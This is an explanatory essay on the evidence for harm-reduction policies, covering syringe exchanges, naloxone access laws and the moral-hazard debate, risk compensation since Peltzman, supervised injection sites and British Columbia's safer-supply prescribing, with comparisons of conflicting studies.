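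Other doubts are harder to remove. The team could test only the syringes that people brought back, and by one estimate about 30 per cent of those it gave out were never returned. If people shared the missing syringes more than the rest, the risk fell by less than the tests suggest. Up to 60 per cent of clients also dropped out, and the returned syringes would look cleaner if infected people were more likely to leave. The panel accepted that the exchange had lowered clients' risk but advised caution about the 33 per cent figure.

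This was enough for state politicians. *Let the Needles Do the Talking!*, the team's own account, reports that Connecticut's legislature kept funding the exchange, extended the service to Bridgeport and Hartford, and decriminalised syringe possession.

### Comparing cities, and the results from Montreal and Vancouver

By 1994 researchers had estimated the rate of new HIV infections among exchange clients in 14 cities. The rate was low in almost all of them, including cities where the virus was already widespread. The evidence was encouraging but weak. The estimates came from a mix of blood tests, clients' own reports and models, and there were no comparison groups.

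Montreal was the exception, with a high rate of new infections. The full study, Bruneau and colleagues' *High-Rates of HIV-Infection Among Injection-Drug Users Participating in Needle Exchange Programs* (1997), appeared three years later. It found that people who used the city's exchanges were more likely to catch HIV than people who did not, even after adjusting for other differences between the two groups. In the same year, *Needle Exchange Is Not Enough* (Strathdee and colleagues, 1997) described an epidemic in Vancouver, where an exchange had operated since 1988 and was giving out more than two million needles a year. An early evaluation there found that HIV was more common among people who used the exchange weekly than among those who used it less often or not at all.

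Defenders of exchanges replied that the programmes had attracted people who were at the highest risk. This can make a comparison between clients and other injectors misleading even when an exchange works well. Suppose a city has 1,000 uninfected injectors. Without an exchange, 300 of them would catch HIV at a rate of 12 per 100 a year and the other 700 at 2 per 100. An exchange attracts 240 people from the high-risk group and 140 from the low-risk group, and it cuts every client's risk by a third. Clients then catch HIV at a rate of about 5.5 per 100 a year and other injectors at about 3. The exchange prevents about ten infections a year, yet its clients are nearly twice as likely as other injectors to become infected.

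Montreal fits this account quite well. The exchange was in an area known for prostitution and was open in the middle of the night. Pharmacies sold syringes without a prescription, so people with steadier lives could buy them during the day. Many of the exchange's clients injected cocaine and sold sex. The early results showed that people who got all their sterile syringes from the exchange were at much lower risk than those who used several sources. If going to the exchange increased the risk, the people who relied on it most should have fared worse.

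Self-selection doesn't settle the matter, because the researchers had already adjusted for the risks they could measure. The explanation therefore depends on risks they had missed or measured badly. People who rely on one source may also be more cautious in other ways. Self-selection might also explain the good result in Tacoma, and anyone who uses it to dismiss the bad result in Montreal has to take that possibility equally seriously. The Tacoma findings are more credible because they came from several kinds of study, and no single bias would account for all of them.

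The other likely explanation is that the exchanges did not supply enough syringes. People inject cocaine much more often than heroin, sometimes many times a day, but Montreal's exchange gave out no more than 15 syringes a visit and Vancouver's had a strict weekly limit. Des Jarlais, Pinkerton and colleagues attribute the Vancouver outbreak mainly to a shift from heroin to cocaine and the concentration of poverty in one district. If so, the exchanges did little harm but fell well short of what was needed. The Montreal researchers did not think their results justified closing exchanges. According to a news report reposted by the Media Awareness Project (*Needles tradein failing*), an editorial published alongside their study called for "not less needle exchange, but more".

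According to *The discordance between evidence and health policy in the United States*, however, opponents in Congress cited the Canadian results for years as a sign that free needles might increase drug use, and argued that without randomised trials nobody had proved that exchanges were safe or effective.

### What the expert reviews concluded

The demand for a randomised trial was understandable, since one in Hong Kong had shown that methadone worked. But doctors there could control who received the drug, whereas people given sterile syringes could pass them on to friends in the comparison group. A syringe trial would also have needed thousands of participants to detect a difference in HIV infection rates, and would have denied some of them sterile syringes during a fatal epidemic.

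Reviewers therefore had to decide how much weight to give weaker evidence. GAO counted a result only if it was statistically significant and came from a published study that attributed it to the exchange alone. It found that needle sharing had fallen in two projects and risen in a third, in Manchester, where other drug users had pressed clients to share their supplies. Five projects had good evidence on clients' drug use, and in none of the five did it show an increase. No project had good evidence on whether exchanges led new people to start injecting. GAO concluded that exchanges "may hold some promise".

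A University of California team working for the federal government reached a similar view in 1993 after reviewing nearly 2,000 sources. Of the 14 acceptable studies of needle sharing, ten showed less sharing and none showed more. But only two of the 21 studies of HIV rates were acceptable, and the team doubted that studies of this kind could ever provide clear evidence. Five federal health agencies submitted reviews of the report that December. The public didn't see these reviews until March 1995, when the Drug Policy Foundation (1995), a private group, released them.

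The National Research Council's panel went further later that year. It argued that rejecting everything short of a randomised trial "amounts to denying the possibility of learning from experience". It asked whether the different findings from one city were consistent with each other, rather than grading each study alone. If an exchange prevents infections, it should give out many syringes, reach a large share of local injectors and reduce sharing, and its most frequent clients should show the largest changes. Tacoma and New Haven passed most of these checks. The panel urged the Surgeon General to make the finding that would lift the ban.

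With this method, reviewers who expect a consistent story may find one too easily. The panel reduced that risk by looking for rival explanations and testing them against the data. It could say only that the existing evidence pointed against the fear that exchanges would create new drug users. In Amsterdam, for example, the share of drug users who were under 22 fell from 14 to 3 per cent between 1983 and 1988, a period in which the exchange opened and expanded. The long-term effects remained unknown.

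### The ban outlasts the proof

In April 1998 the health secretary, Donna Shalala, found that exchanges reduced HIV transmission and did not encourage drug use. On the same day, the Clinton administration announced that it would keep the ban on federal funding. According to Des Jarlais, it knew that Congress would reject any attempt to fund exchanges. The advocacy group Public Citizen responded with a statement titled *Up to 10,000 Americans Unnecessarily Infected with HIV During Clinton Presidency* (1998). The number is the group's estimate, but the administration did not dispute that exchanges work.

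Des Jarlais takes the episode as proof that politics, not a lack of evidence, kept the ban in place. That is clearly true of 1998 but less clear for 1988, when there was barely any American evidence and a cautious legislator could sincerely have wanted more. Such a legislator, however, would have funded research and said in advance what result would be enough.

The pressure on research returned under President George W. Bush. Drucker reports in *Witch-hunt* (2005) that the health department began "special reviews" of all its current research grants involving harm reduction, sex and drugs.

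Congress dropped the syringe ban from its annual spending laws at the end of 2009. The separate clause from 1988 still applied to grants for drug treatment, and it required the Surgeon General to find that exchanges reduced drug abuse as well as HIV. The Surgeon General, Regina Benjamin, made that finding in February 2011. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Determination That a Demonstration Needle Exchange Program Would Be Effective* (2011) relied largely on a study in which new exchange clients were five times as likely to enter drug treatment as people who did not use an exchange. In December 2011 Congress restored the ban in its spending laws.

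### Scott County and after

Scott County, in rural southern Indiana, has about 24,000 people and had 181 new HIV infections in 2015. An outbreak at the same rate in New York City would infect about 65,000 people. Residents had become dependent on prescription painkillers and begun to inject them. Syringe exchange was illegal in Indiana.

Indiana had found 26 cases when it announced the outbreak in February, and 166 by 4 June. NYN Media's *Harm Reduction* reports that Governor Mike Pence still opposed free needles as a drug policy but accepted them as a way to stop the outbreak. The state then legalised exchanges, and neighbouring states followed.

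Congress, with Republicans in control of both houses, also relaxed the federal ban, though it provided no new money. Programmes still could not buy needles with federal funds, but they could pay for staff, rent and other services if local health officials, consulting the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found that the area had or was at risk of an HIV outbreak or a significant rise in hepatitis. Drug Policy Facts' *Modification and Partial Lifting of the Federal Ban on Funding* reproduces the text of the law. Needles are a small part of an exchange's costs, so the remaining restriction had little practical effect on most programmes.

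The new test required evidence of danger instead of evidence that exchanges work. Scott County's outbreak added little to what researchers knew about exchanges and was far smaller than New York's epidemic, but health officials could count its cases week by week, whereas much of New York's epidemic had spread before anyone could detect it. The outbreak also happened in a conservative rural area, and Des Jarlais attributes much of the earlier hostility to the association of drugs with racial minorities. The outbreak worked as a warning shot, but only after nearly 200 people had caught a lifelong infection, and a known measure could probably have prevented many of those cases.

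Its effect was also incomplete. According to *Two steps forward, one step back*, 14 states had no syringe exchange in 2017, and existing programmes met about 3 per cent of the estimated need. Many exchanges now also hand out naloxone, which has led to a separate argument about overdose deaths.

Some places have since moved to close or restrict exchanges. In 2021 Scott County's commissioners voted to close the exchange that had opened during the outbreak. That year West Virginia passed a law requiring exchanges to obtain a licence and clients to show state identification. The Trump administration's executive order of July 2025 leaves the remaining federal support for exchanges open to challenge. The 1988 clause requiring that an exchange reduce drug abuse was still in the U.S. Code in November 2025.

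## Naloxone and the claim that safety encourages risk

Opioids kill by slowing breathing until it stops. Naloxone competes with them for the same receptors in the nervous system. It usually takes effect within two or three minutes, according to *Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone* (Peet, Powell and Pacula, 2024). It has no potential for abuse, and American regulators approved it in 1971. But for decades pharmacies could supply it only to the patient named on a doctor's prescription, even though somebody else usually has to give it. By mid-2017 every state had relaxed the rule, and many let people buy naloxone without seeing a doctor.

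Some politicians thought wider access to naloxone would make drug use worse. A Pennsylvania state senator told a public hearing that young people were "having opioid parties with no fear of overdose". Doleac and Mukherjee (2018) quote the remark in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* and describe two ways wider access could raise opioid use. First, if each use is less likely to kill, some people may start using opioids, take more of them or choose stronger ones. Second, people who survive an overdose may go on using.

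Only the first of these is moral hazard. The second happens because the drug works, and the statistician Andrew Gelman objected to treating it as an unintended harm. In *The moral hazard of quantitative social science* (2018), he argues that saving the lives of people who use drugs is a benefit, and presumably one the legislators wanted.

The two also have different effects on deaths. A police officer in Dayton, Ohio, complained that his force had revived the same man 20 times. Without naloxone, the man would probably have been counted as one death, but instead he is counted as 20 overdoses and perhaps a death some years later. Survival can therefore add to overdoses, hospital visits and thefts, but it can only postpone or prevent the survivor's own death. If wider access to naloxone increases total deaths, people must be taking more risks, or survivors must be drawing others into drug use.

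### Peltzman's study of car safety

The general claim that safety encourages risk comes from research on cars. According to *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, Lave and Weber suggested in 1970 that drivers might respond to safety devices by driving less carefully, and the economist Sam Peltzman tested the idea in 1975. In the 1960s the American government had begun to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns, and other safety features. Peltzman used earlier trends in road deaths, and their relation to economic and other conditions, to estimate the rules' effect.

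Peltzman's most confident result, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died. He tentatively suggested that drivers who felt safer drove more aggressively, which endangered people outside their cars. The abstract of his companion monograph, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), makes the weaker claim that the evidence is "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

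Other researchers soon disputed the size of the effect. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found that the rules had saved lives, with little or no sign of offsetting by drivers. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but the direct protection from the devices was much larger. Most later tests also found some offsetting.

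Peltzman's claim that drivers respond to safety has therefore held up better than his claim that their response cancels out the safety benefit. The economist David Henderson distinguishes the two claims in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. He recalls slowing from about 65 miles an hour to 55 while his young daughter unbuckled her seat belt to fetch a book. Drivers can adjust to risk in this way, but nothing in the theory requires them to adjust so much that the death toll stays the same. Henderson also points out that driving faster in a safer car saves time, a benefit that a count of deaths leaves out.

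### The break-even point

A short calculation gives the growth in use that would cancel a safety measure's benefit. Let *N* be the number of times people do something risky and *h* the average harm each time, so that total harm is *N* × *h*. A measure cuts the harm per use by a fraction *e*, and people respond by increasing their use by a fraction *g*. Total harm is then

*N*(1 + *g*) × *h*(1 − *e*)

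This exceeds the original total only if (1 + *g*)(1 − *e*) is greater than 1, which means that

*g* > *e* / (1 − *e*)

A measure that cuts harm per use by 10 per cent fails to reduce total harm if use grows by more than about 11 per cent. Use would have to more than double to outweigh a 50 per cent cut, and grow more than tenfold to outweigh a 90 per cent cut, so strong measures are much harder to cancel than weak ones. Henderson cites a study of a strong measure in stock-car racing. After the sport required drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint, accidents per race rose, but serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared.

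The formula assumes that the additional uses are about as dangerous as the old ones. If people feel safe enough to switch to a stronger drug, the harm per use falls by less than the measure alone would achieve, which lowers the break-even point. The calculation also has to be done separately for each kind of harm. Doleac and Mukherjee cite one study in which the extra risk-taking due to seat belts was small compared with the protection, and another in which car insurance caused a large increase in road deaths. The formula would predict this difference, because a seat belt makes a crash less deadly while insurance only makes it less expensive. Insurance therefore has an *e* of zero for deaths, so any additional risk-taking increases them.

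### A natural experiment with state laws

Naloxone should have a fairly high *e* when somebody is there to give it, and an *e* of zero when a person overdoses alone. The average depends on how many people carry the drug and whether they use it in time, so nobody can work it out from the pharmacology. Researchers have mostly studied what happened after states made naloxone easier to get.

States changed their naloxone laws at different times, which Doleac and Mukherjee treated as a natural experiment. They compared the change in each outcome in places where a law had taken effect with the change over the same period in places where one had not yet taken effect. They adjusted for national trends, a steady trend in each state, and other drug laws. Their main results cover urban areas through 2015.

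After the laws took effect, opioid-related emergency-room visits rose by 15 per cent, arrests for possessing opioids by 17 per cent, and thefts in which police recorded an opioid by 30 per cent. Opioid deaths did not change on average, though they rose by 14 per cent in the Midwest. Doleac and Mukherjee concluded that naloxone had made each use safer and that people had responded by using more. If emergency visits track drug use, these figures imply that the laws cut the risk of death per use by about 13 per cent, but that a 15 per cent rise in use cancelled the gain.

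The theft figure amounts to only 0.4 more thefts a month per million residents, or about five a year in a city of a million people, and the change in total theft was too small to distinguish from zero. Emergency visits are also an ambiguous proxy. They could rise because more people overdose, because more of those who overdose live long enough to reach hospital, or because bystanders who know about naloxone are more willing to call an ambulance. Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledge the last possibility, but reply that deaths should then have fallen. They also say they could not separate moral hazard from the effect of keeping people alive.

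The Midwest result lost statistical significance when Doleac and Mukherjee left out Michigan. In the Northeast, leaving out New York turned an apparent fall in deaths into a rise larger than the one in the Midwest. Timing is also a problem, because most of the laws date from 2014 or later, just as illicit fentanyl was spreading. Adjusting for a steady trend in each state would not remove the effect of a deadly drug that arrived suddenly. Doleac and Mukherjee found that suicides, heart disease deaths and road deaths did not change with the laws, which counts against declining health or a general taste for risk as the explanation, but not against fentanyl. Gelman looked at their graphs and could not see the jump in Midwestern deaths without the fitted lines. He found the evidence not very compelling, though he did not say the conclusion was wrong.

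The working paper caused an uproar, and the two economists answered their critics within weeks. Doleac and Mukherjee (2018), in *The moral hazard of life-saving innovations*, report that their results didn't change when they adjusted for the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, or when they used earlier dates for the laws in five states where the right date was debatable. Some critics doubted that the laws had done much to distribute naloxone. The economists replied that ineffective laws would have produced no results, so the results suggested that the laws had worked. That inference is reasonable if the results are real, but it isn't evidence that they are.

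Doleac and Mukherjee published the final version four years later as *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022). They again report more emergency visits and more theft, with no measurable net fall in deaths. They removed the claim about the Midwest from the abstract, where they write that naloxone has "a clear and important role in harm reduction".

### Alexeev's re-analysis

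Sergey Alexeev, a health economist at the University of Sydney, tried to reproduce these results and could not. In *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, Alexeev (2026) argues that nobody can verify where Doleac and Mukherjee's Google search data came from, that they got the dates of some laws wrong, and that their tests of statistical significance were invalid. They had used the search data as evidence that the laws made people more interested in naloxone and less interested in drug treatment.

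Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper* gives more detail, though the magazine supports harm reduction and its account is one-sided. Alexeev found that the hospital data was missing quarters for 15 states and that the figures for another 10 did not match the original study. The hospital data also left out West Virginia and Pennsylvania, where overdoses were especially common. In the police data, opioid-related thefts fell almost to zero in 2015, which did not fit the published results.

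He then analyzed emergency admissions himself with a triple difference design. This method takes the kind of comparison Doleac and Mukherjee made and subtracts the same comparison for something the laws should not have affected, so that unrelated changes cancel out. Alexeev found that the laws did not increase admissions, and he told Filter that the estimate was "a very precise zero".

Doleac and Mukherjee do not appear to have published a reply. Their 2018 answer covers part of the complaint about dates but not the missing data or the statistical tests. Until they respond, the rise in emergency visits is too doubtful to support a claim about moral hazard. Alexeev's finding of zero effect on emergency admissions is also limited, because it is not direct evidence about deaths and it measures the effect of the laws, which may differ from the effect of naloxone itself.

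### Laws that delivered little naloxone

Studies of deaths had also disagreed. Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, found that naloxone laws were associated with 9 to 11 per cent fewer opioid deaths and no rise in the recreational use of painkillers. Doleac and Mukherjee thought their estimate was more precise because they used monthly local figures rather than the annual state figures Rees and colleagues used. Their data also included 2015, while Rees and colleagues' data stopped in 2014, before many of the laws existed.

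Peet and colleagues offer an explanation that makes the dispute less important. Until 2016, the naloxone that pharmacies sold had to be injected. A bystander had to draw the right dose from a vial into a syringe and inject all of it into the right part of the body while someone was dying in front of them. Narcan, a nasal spray that needs no training, went on sale in early 2016, just after Doleac and Mukherjee's data end.

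Peet and colleagues studied laws that let pharmacists supply naloxone without a prescription for a particular patient. These laws added 1.41 pharmacy claims for naloxone per 100,000 residents before the nasal spray existed, and 9.20 in the same states after it arrived. Deaths did not change significantly while the laws operated alone, but fell significantly once people could buy the spray. Admissions for opioid treatment also rose, whereas one would expect them to fall if access to naloxone made people less interested in stopping.

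The fall in deaths excludes those involving fentanyl and other synthetic opioids, which had become a large part of the problem. Among racial and ethnic groups, the decline was significant only for non-Hispanic white people. Poor and rural counties gained little extra naloxone.

The early sales figures cast doubt on both halves of the original finding. A law that delivers so little naloxone can't be expected to save many lives, but it also seems unlikely to make drug users feel much safer. But pharmacies weren't the only source. In Baltimore, a city programme went from about 42 kits a month to 769 after Maryland changed its law in October 2015. People might also respond to news about naloxone before they have any.

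### Asking people who inject drugs

Following individuals is a more direct test. *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* (Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues, 2023) used yearly interviews with people who inject drugs in and around Melbourne to compare what 189 of them reported before and after they were trained to use naloxone and given a supply. When the researchers compared each person with themselves and adjusted for things such as housing, income and drug treatment, injecting was 9 per cent lower after training, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 31 per cent lower to 20 per cent higher. The raw average rose from 10.0 injections a week to 12.9, but the earlier figure pools several years of interviews, during which people's lives and drug use changed.

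The study can't rule out a modest increase in injecting, but under the formula a 20 per cent rise would cancel the benefit only if naloxone cut deaths per injection by less than about 17 per cent. The participants also reported no significant change in how often they used drugs alone, which matters because people can't give themselves naloxone while unconscious. None of the five studies in an earlier review found that heroin use increased after people received naloxone.

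Any increase in risk-taking may be small, because naloxone can cause immediate withdrawal in a dependent person and few would plan on needing it. However, people carry it mainly to use on others, and a trained person's friends might take more risks without this showing up in the interviews. In one set of interviews, some Americans in residential treatment described riskier behaviour by themselves or people they knew.

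Death rates for whole communities avoid this problem because they already include the effects of any change in friends' behaviour. *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths* summarises a Massachusetts study that compared communities with and without naloxone programmes. Compared with communities that had no programme, opioid overdose deaths were 27 per cent lower in those that had trained some residents and supplied them with naloxone, and 46 per cent lower in those that had trained more. The communities had not been chosen at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap. But if moral hazard were large enough to cancel the benefit, the communities with the most naloxone should not have had the largest reduction.

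### When a measure prevents one harm and not another

Syringe exchange is a harder case. Studies from the 1990s found little sign that it increased drug use, but most were small or relied on what clients said. In *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction*, Packham (2022) used county records of HIV diagnoses and drug deaths to compare 79 counties where exchanges opened between 2009 and 2016 with counties that had none. After an exchange opened, HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18.2 per cent, but opioid deaths rose by 21.6 per cent.

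In absolute terms, that is roughly one fewer HIV diagnosis and two or three more deaths a year in each county. If both estimates are right, these exchanges did more harm than good, at least over the few years Packham studied. The estimate for deaths is also more robust. She repeated the analysis in 105 ways, and deaths rose in all of them. The rise was significant at the usual 5 per cent level in 76. HIV diagnoses fell in 95, but only 24 of the HIV estimates were significant, even at the looser 10 per cent level.

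Packham suggests that exchanges make injecting cheaper and introduce clients to other users and perhaps to new suppliers. Any such effect should show up in overdoses, because a sterile syringe makes an injection much less likely to transmit HIV but does not make the drug less deadly. For overdose, *e* is zero unless the exchange also supplies naloxone or gets people into treatment. Without either, even a small increase in injecting causes more deaths. Over half of American exchanges gave out naloxone, but at one in Portsmouth, Ohio, only 1 per cent of clients accepted a referral to treatment.

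The main doubt is whether the exchanges caused the deaths. Counties don't open them at random, and a county that sees injecting spread may open one just as its overdose problem is about to get worse. Packham found no difference in trends before the openings, which is some evidence against this, but the increase was largest in rural counties and in places where exchanges opened after fentanyl arrived. Fentanyl could have reached those places at about the same time for unrelated reasons. It is also possible that the exchanges did lead people to take more risks, and that fentanyl made those risks far more lethal than they would have been in New Haven in 1990. We can't tell from her data which explanation is right, but the finding is serious enough that a health department opening an exchange today should also provide naloxone and count overdoses as well as infections.

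Doleac and Mukherjee cite a similar case from HIV medicine, a 2006 study in which Lakdawalla, Sood and Goldman found that treating people with HIV more than doubled their number of sexual partners and contributed to a large increase in new infections. As with Peltzman's pedestrians, much of the added risk fell on people the safety measure did not protect.

Preventive HIV medicine (PrEP) protects people who don't have the virus, but some fear that those who take it will stop using condoms. Suppose that condoms cut a man's risk of catching HIV by 80 per cent and the medicine cuts it by 95 per cent. If he switches from condoms to the medicine, his risk falls from 20 per cent of the unprotected level to 5 per cent, and he would need to have more than four times as much sex to lose the advantage. A man who never used condoms gains even more. But the medicine does not prevent syphilis or gonorrhoea,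 so the first man loses the protection that condoms gave him against both. A clinic could then see condom use fall, syphilis rise and HIV decline among the same patients.

Falling condom use in that clinic would be evidence of risk compensation, but someone would have to count infections to show that the medicine had failed. Similarly, a formal model of how AI developers respond to safety work can show that they might take more risks, but finding out how much more requires measurements.

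## Prescribed opioids and decriminalisation in British Columbia and Oregon

Insite, North America's first legal supervised injection site, opened in Vancouver's Downtown Eastside in September 2003. People bring drugs bought on the street and inject them while medical staff watch for overdoses. Canada exempted the site from its drug law on condition that researchers rigorously evaluate its effects, as Wood, Kerr and colleagues explain in *Methodology for evaluating Insite* (2004).

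No overdose deaths have been reported inside Insite, but this is limited evidence that the site prevents them overall. A client could inject there in the afternoon and die at home that night, and the site could draw dealers and new users to the neighbourhood. In a 2011 *Lancet* study, Marshall and colleagues therefore counted all fatal overdoses within 500 metres of Insite, whether or not the person had ever used it. The rate fell by 35 per cent after the site opened, from 253.8 to about 165 deaths per 100,000 person-years. It fell by about 9 per cent in the rest of the city, so the site does not seem to have simply moved deaths elsewhere.

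This is a single comparison of the area around one building. *The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons*, which reviews the research on supervised sites, rates the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. Results were less clear for later sites. Panagiotoglou (2022), in *Evaluating the population-level effects of overdose prevention sites and supervised consumption sites*, studied 25 sites that opened across British Columbia between 2015 and 2017. Outside the Downtown Eastside, reported overdoses and emergency visits declined in areas with a site, but the trend in deaths did not change.

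British Columbia's next large experiment, prescribing opioids, added drugs to the local supply, unlike supervised sites, where clients use their drugs before they leave.

### Safer supply

In March 2020 British Columbia issued emergency guidance that let doctors and nurse practitioners prescribe pharmaceutical drugs to people at risk from the street supply, which was contaminated with fentanyl. It was first meant to let people isolate during the pandemic without going into withdrawal. In July 2021 the province made the policy, which supporters called "safer supply", permanent. The main drug was hydromorphone, an opioid painkiller, and a patient could receive up to 14 tablets a day. The prescriber decided whether anyone had to watch the patient take them.

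The programme was open to people who had declined methadone or other treatment, so it was a looser form of harm reduction than a methadone clinic. It also relied much more on trust, because patients typically left the pharmacy with at least a day's tablets, which other people wanted to buy.

### What happened to the recipients

*Effect of Risk Mitigation Guidance for opioid and stimulant dispensations on mortality* (Slaunwhite, Min and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2024) used linked health records for 70,360 people in British Columbia with opioid use disorder. Of these, 5,356 received safer-supply opioids between March 2020 and August 2021. The researchers matched each of them with a similar person who had not yet received any, using age, housing, past overdoses, other treatment and dozens of other details from the records. For each week, they then checked whether people who had collected the drugs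 were less likely to die in the week that followed.

After adjustment, the risk of death from any cause was 61 per cent lower in the week after a person received at least one day's supply of prescribed opioids, and the risk of a fatal overdose was 55 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 25 to 73 per cent). Converted to annual rates, the unadjusted figures are about 14 deaths per 1,000 person-years for weeks with the drugs and 35 for weeks without them. The difference is close to the one Sordo and colleagues found between people in and out of methadone treatment.

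About half of the recipients were also taking methadone or a similar medicine, which the researchers adjusted for. The estimate was similar among people who had not taken such a medicine in the previous month, but that group was too small to rule out the possibility of no effect. Other medical care from the prescribers may also have helped.

The results for people who collected drugs on four or more days a week are harder to believe. Their risk of death was 91 per cent lower, a much larger effect than researchers have found for methadone. As with patients who leave methadone treatment, people who stop collecting their drugs may already be in crisis. Slaunwhite and colleagues adjusted for changes in people's recorded health, but pharmacy and hospital records don't show events such as a recent loss of housing.

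The drugs also made no measurable difference to emergency visits and hospital admissions for overdose. Shawn Bugden, a co-author of the rival population studies, called this lack of benefit "puzzling" in an interview for CTV News' *Studies on B.C. safer supply emerge, finding different answers to different questions*. He also thought one week was a short period. Paxton Bach, a co-author of the *BMJ* study, replied that a lower risk each week adds up for someone who stays in the programme for a year.

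### What happened in the province

Nguyen, Mital and colleagues (2024), in *British Columbia's Safer Opioid Supply Policy and Opioid Outcomes*, compared the change in hospital admissions for opioid poisoning across British Columbia with the change in Manitoba and Saskatchewan, which had no such policy. By early 2022, the quarterly admission rate had risen by 3.2 per 100,000 people more in British Columbia than in the comparison provinces, an increase of about 63 per cent on the rate before the policy.

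Nguyen, Mital and colleagues extended the data to the end of 2023 in a second paper, *Safer Opioid Supply, Subsequent Drug Decriminalization, and Opioid Overdoses* (2025). They compared British Columbia with a weighted average of six other provinces, with the weights chosen so that its earlier trends resembled British Columbia's. British Columbia also decriminalised the possession of small amounts of drugs in January 2023, so the 2023 figures reflect both policies.

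| Comparison | Change in hospital admissions (95% interval) | Change in opioid deaths (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper, two provinces | +3.2 (0.9 to 5.6) | +1.6 (−1.3 to 4.5) |
| 2024 paper, four provinces | +2.4 (0.5 to 4.3) | +1.2 (−0.7 to 3.2) |
| 2024 paper, six provinces | +2.0 (0.6 to 3.4) | +0.4 (−4.8 to 5.5) |
| 2025 paper, safer supply alone | +1.66 (0.41 to 2.92) | +1.06 (−3.02 to 5.15) |
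| 2025 paper, with decriminalisation | +2.94 (1.51 to 4.37) | +1.59 (−2.51 to 5.69) |

All figures are per 100,000 people per quarter. Better comparisons reduce the estimated effect of safer supply on admissions from 63 per cent to 33 per cent but do not eliminate it. The 2025 paper's estimate amounts to about 93 additional admissions a quarter. The change in deaths is too uncertain to support either side.

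Only one province had the policy, so anything else that changed there in 2020 could be responsible for the rise in admissions. Bach considered it "a very tenuous assumption" that British Columbia would otherwise have followed the same path as other provinces, since each had its own version of the drug crisis. The timing gives this doubt some support, because admissions jumped from 5.03 per 100,000 in the last quarter of 2019 to 8.73 in the third quarter of 2020, when the programme was about six months old and still adding a few hundred people a month. But the pandemic also hit the comparison provinces, and the estimate in the 2024 paper rose slightly when the team left out the first pandemic year. The team could not measure whether street drugs had become more dangerous in British Columbia than elsewhere. In *British Columbia's "Safer Opioid Supply" Policy Associated With Increased Opioid-related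 Hospitalizations*, a physician's commentary on the first paper, Fox (2024) considers both this and the leakage of prescribed drugs as possible explanations.

Another criticism is that the hospital data miss many overdoses. Nyx, Kalicum and Kerr (2025), in *Overdose and British Columbia's hospital system*, point out that in 2018 paramedics took 8,811 people to hospital after opioid overdoses, while federal statistics recorded only 3,512 emergency visits for opioid poisoning. Nyx and Kalicum aren't neutral, since they had co-founded a Vancouver club that supplied drug users with tested drugs, but the gap is real. It would not by itself undermine the result, because if hospitals miss 60 per cent of cases both before and after a policy, the percentage change will still be right. To undermine the result, the critics would need to show that recording improved in British Columbia around 2020 but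 not elsewhere.

Lisa Lapointe, the province's former chief coroner, objected that the data stopped in 2023 and missed a significant fall in deaths the next year, according to Global News' *Study linking B.C. drug policies to overdose hospitalizations questioned*. But deaths later fell across North America, including in places that had never tried safer supply, so the decline is weak evidence for the policy.

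### How both findings could be true

Both research teams agree that their results are compatible. Bugden said it would be "absurd" to treat his team's first paper as definitive evidence that safer supply does not work.

A rough calculation shows that the 2025 paper could not have detected the programme's effect on deaths, even if the drugs caused the whole difference in the *BMJ* study's unadjusted overdose figures. In that case, the programme would have prevented about 20 fatal overdoses in 17 months, or fewer than four a quarter. The 2025 paper's interval, applied to a population of 5.6 million, runs from about 170 fewer deaths a quarter to about 290 more.

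About 65,000 people with opioid use disorder did not receive the drugs during the *BMJ* study, compared with a few thousand who did. If all 93 extra hospital admissions a quarter came from the larger group, that would be one for every 700 people. A doctor or an outreach worker would not notice such a small change, but across the province it could outweigh a real improvement among the patients who received the drugs.

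The *BMJ* study could not have found such an effect, because its comparison group lived in the same province. If prescribed tablets were making other drug users less safe, the comparison group would have done worse, and the recipients would have looked better by contrast. This bias is probably small, since each person outside the programme would face little extra risk, but a good result for recipients is still not evidence that nobody else was harmed.

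Hospital admissions are an ambiguous proxy here, as in the naloxone studies, because they can rise when more people survive an overdose or call for help. Nguyen and colleagues accept both possibilities, but neither explains why deaths did not clearly fall.

### Diversion and witnessed doses

Diversion means that prescribed drugs reach people they were not meant for. Hydromorphone is much weaker than fentanyl, so a patient with a high tolerance may get little relief from it and has a reason to sell the tablets or trade them for something stronger. The buyer may be another dependent user, who is safer with hydromorphone than with street fentanyl, or a teenager with no tolerance, who could overdose. Counting diverted tablets therefore doesn't show whether diversion prevented overdoses or caused them.

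Even a small programme can release a lot of drugs. In June 2023, 4,619 people had prescriptions. If all of them had received the maximum of 14 tablets a day, pharmacies would have dispensed nearly 65,000 tablets daily. If patients had then sold one in ten, about 6,500 a day would have reached the street. The true figures were probably lower, but nobody was measuring them.

The evidence on diversion is patchy. In early 2024, police in Prince George reported finding growing amounts of the programme's medicines in trafficking investigations, while the province's solicitor general said police had told him there was no evidence of widespread diversion. *What Ending Safe Supply Would Change in B.C* (2026), an article on a Vancouver neighbourhood website, describes leaked health ministry slides stating that a "significant proportion" of prescribed opioids was diverted. It also quotes Jake Flood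 of the Umbrella Society, a support organisation in Victoria, whose outreach workers saw the tablets sell for as little as a few dollars and reach teenagers, some of whom went on to fentanyl.

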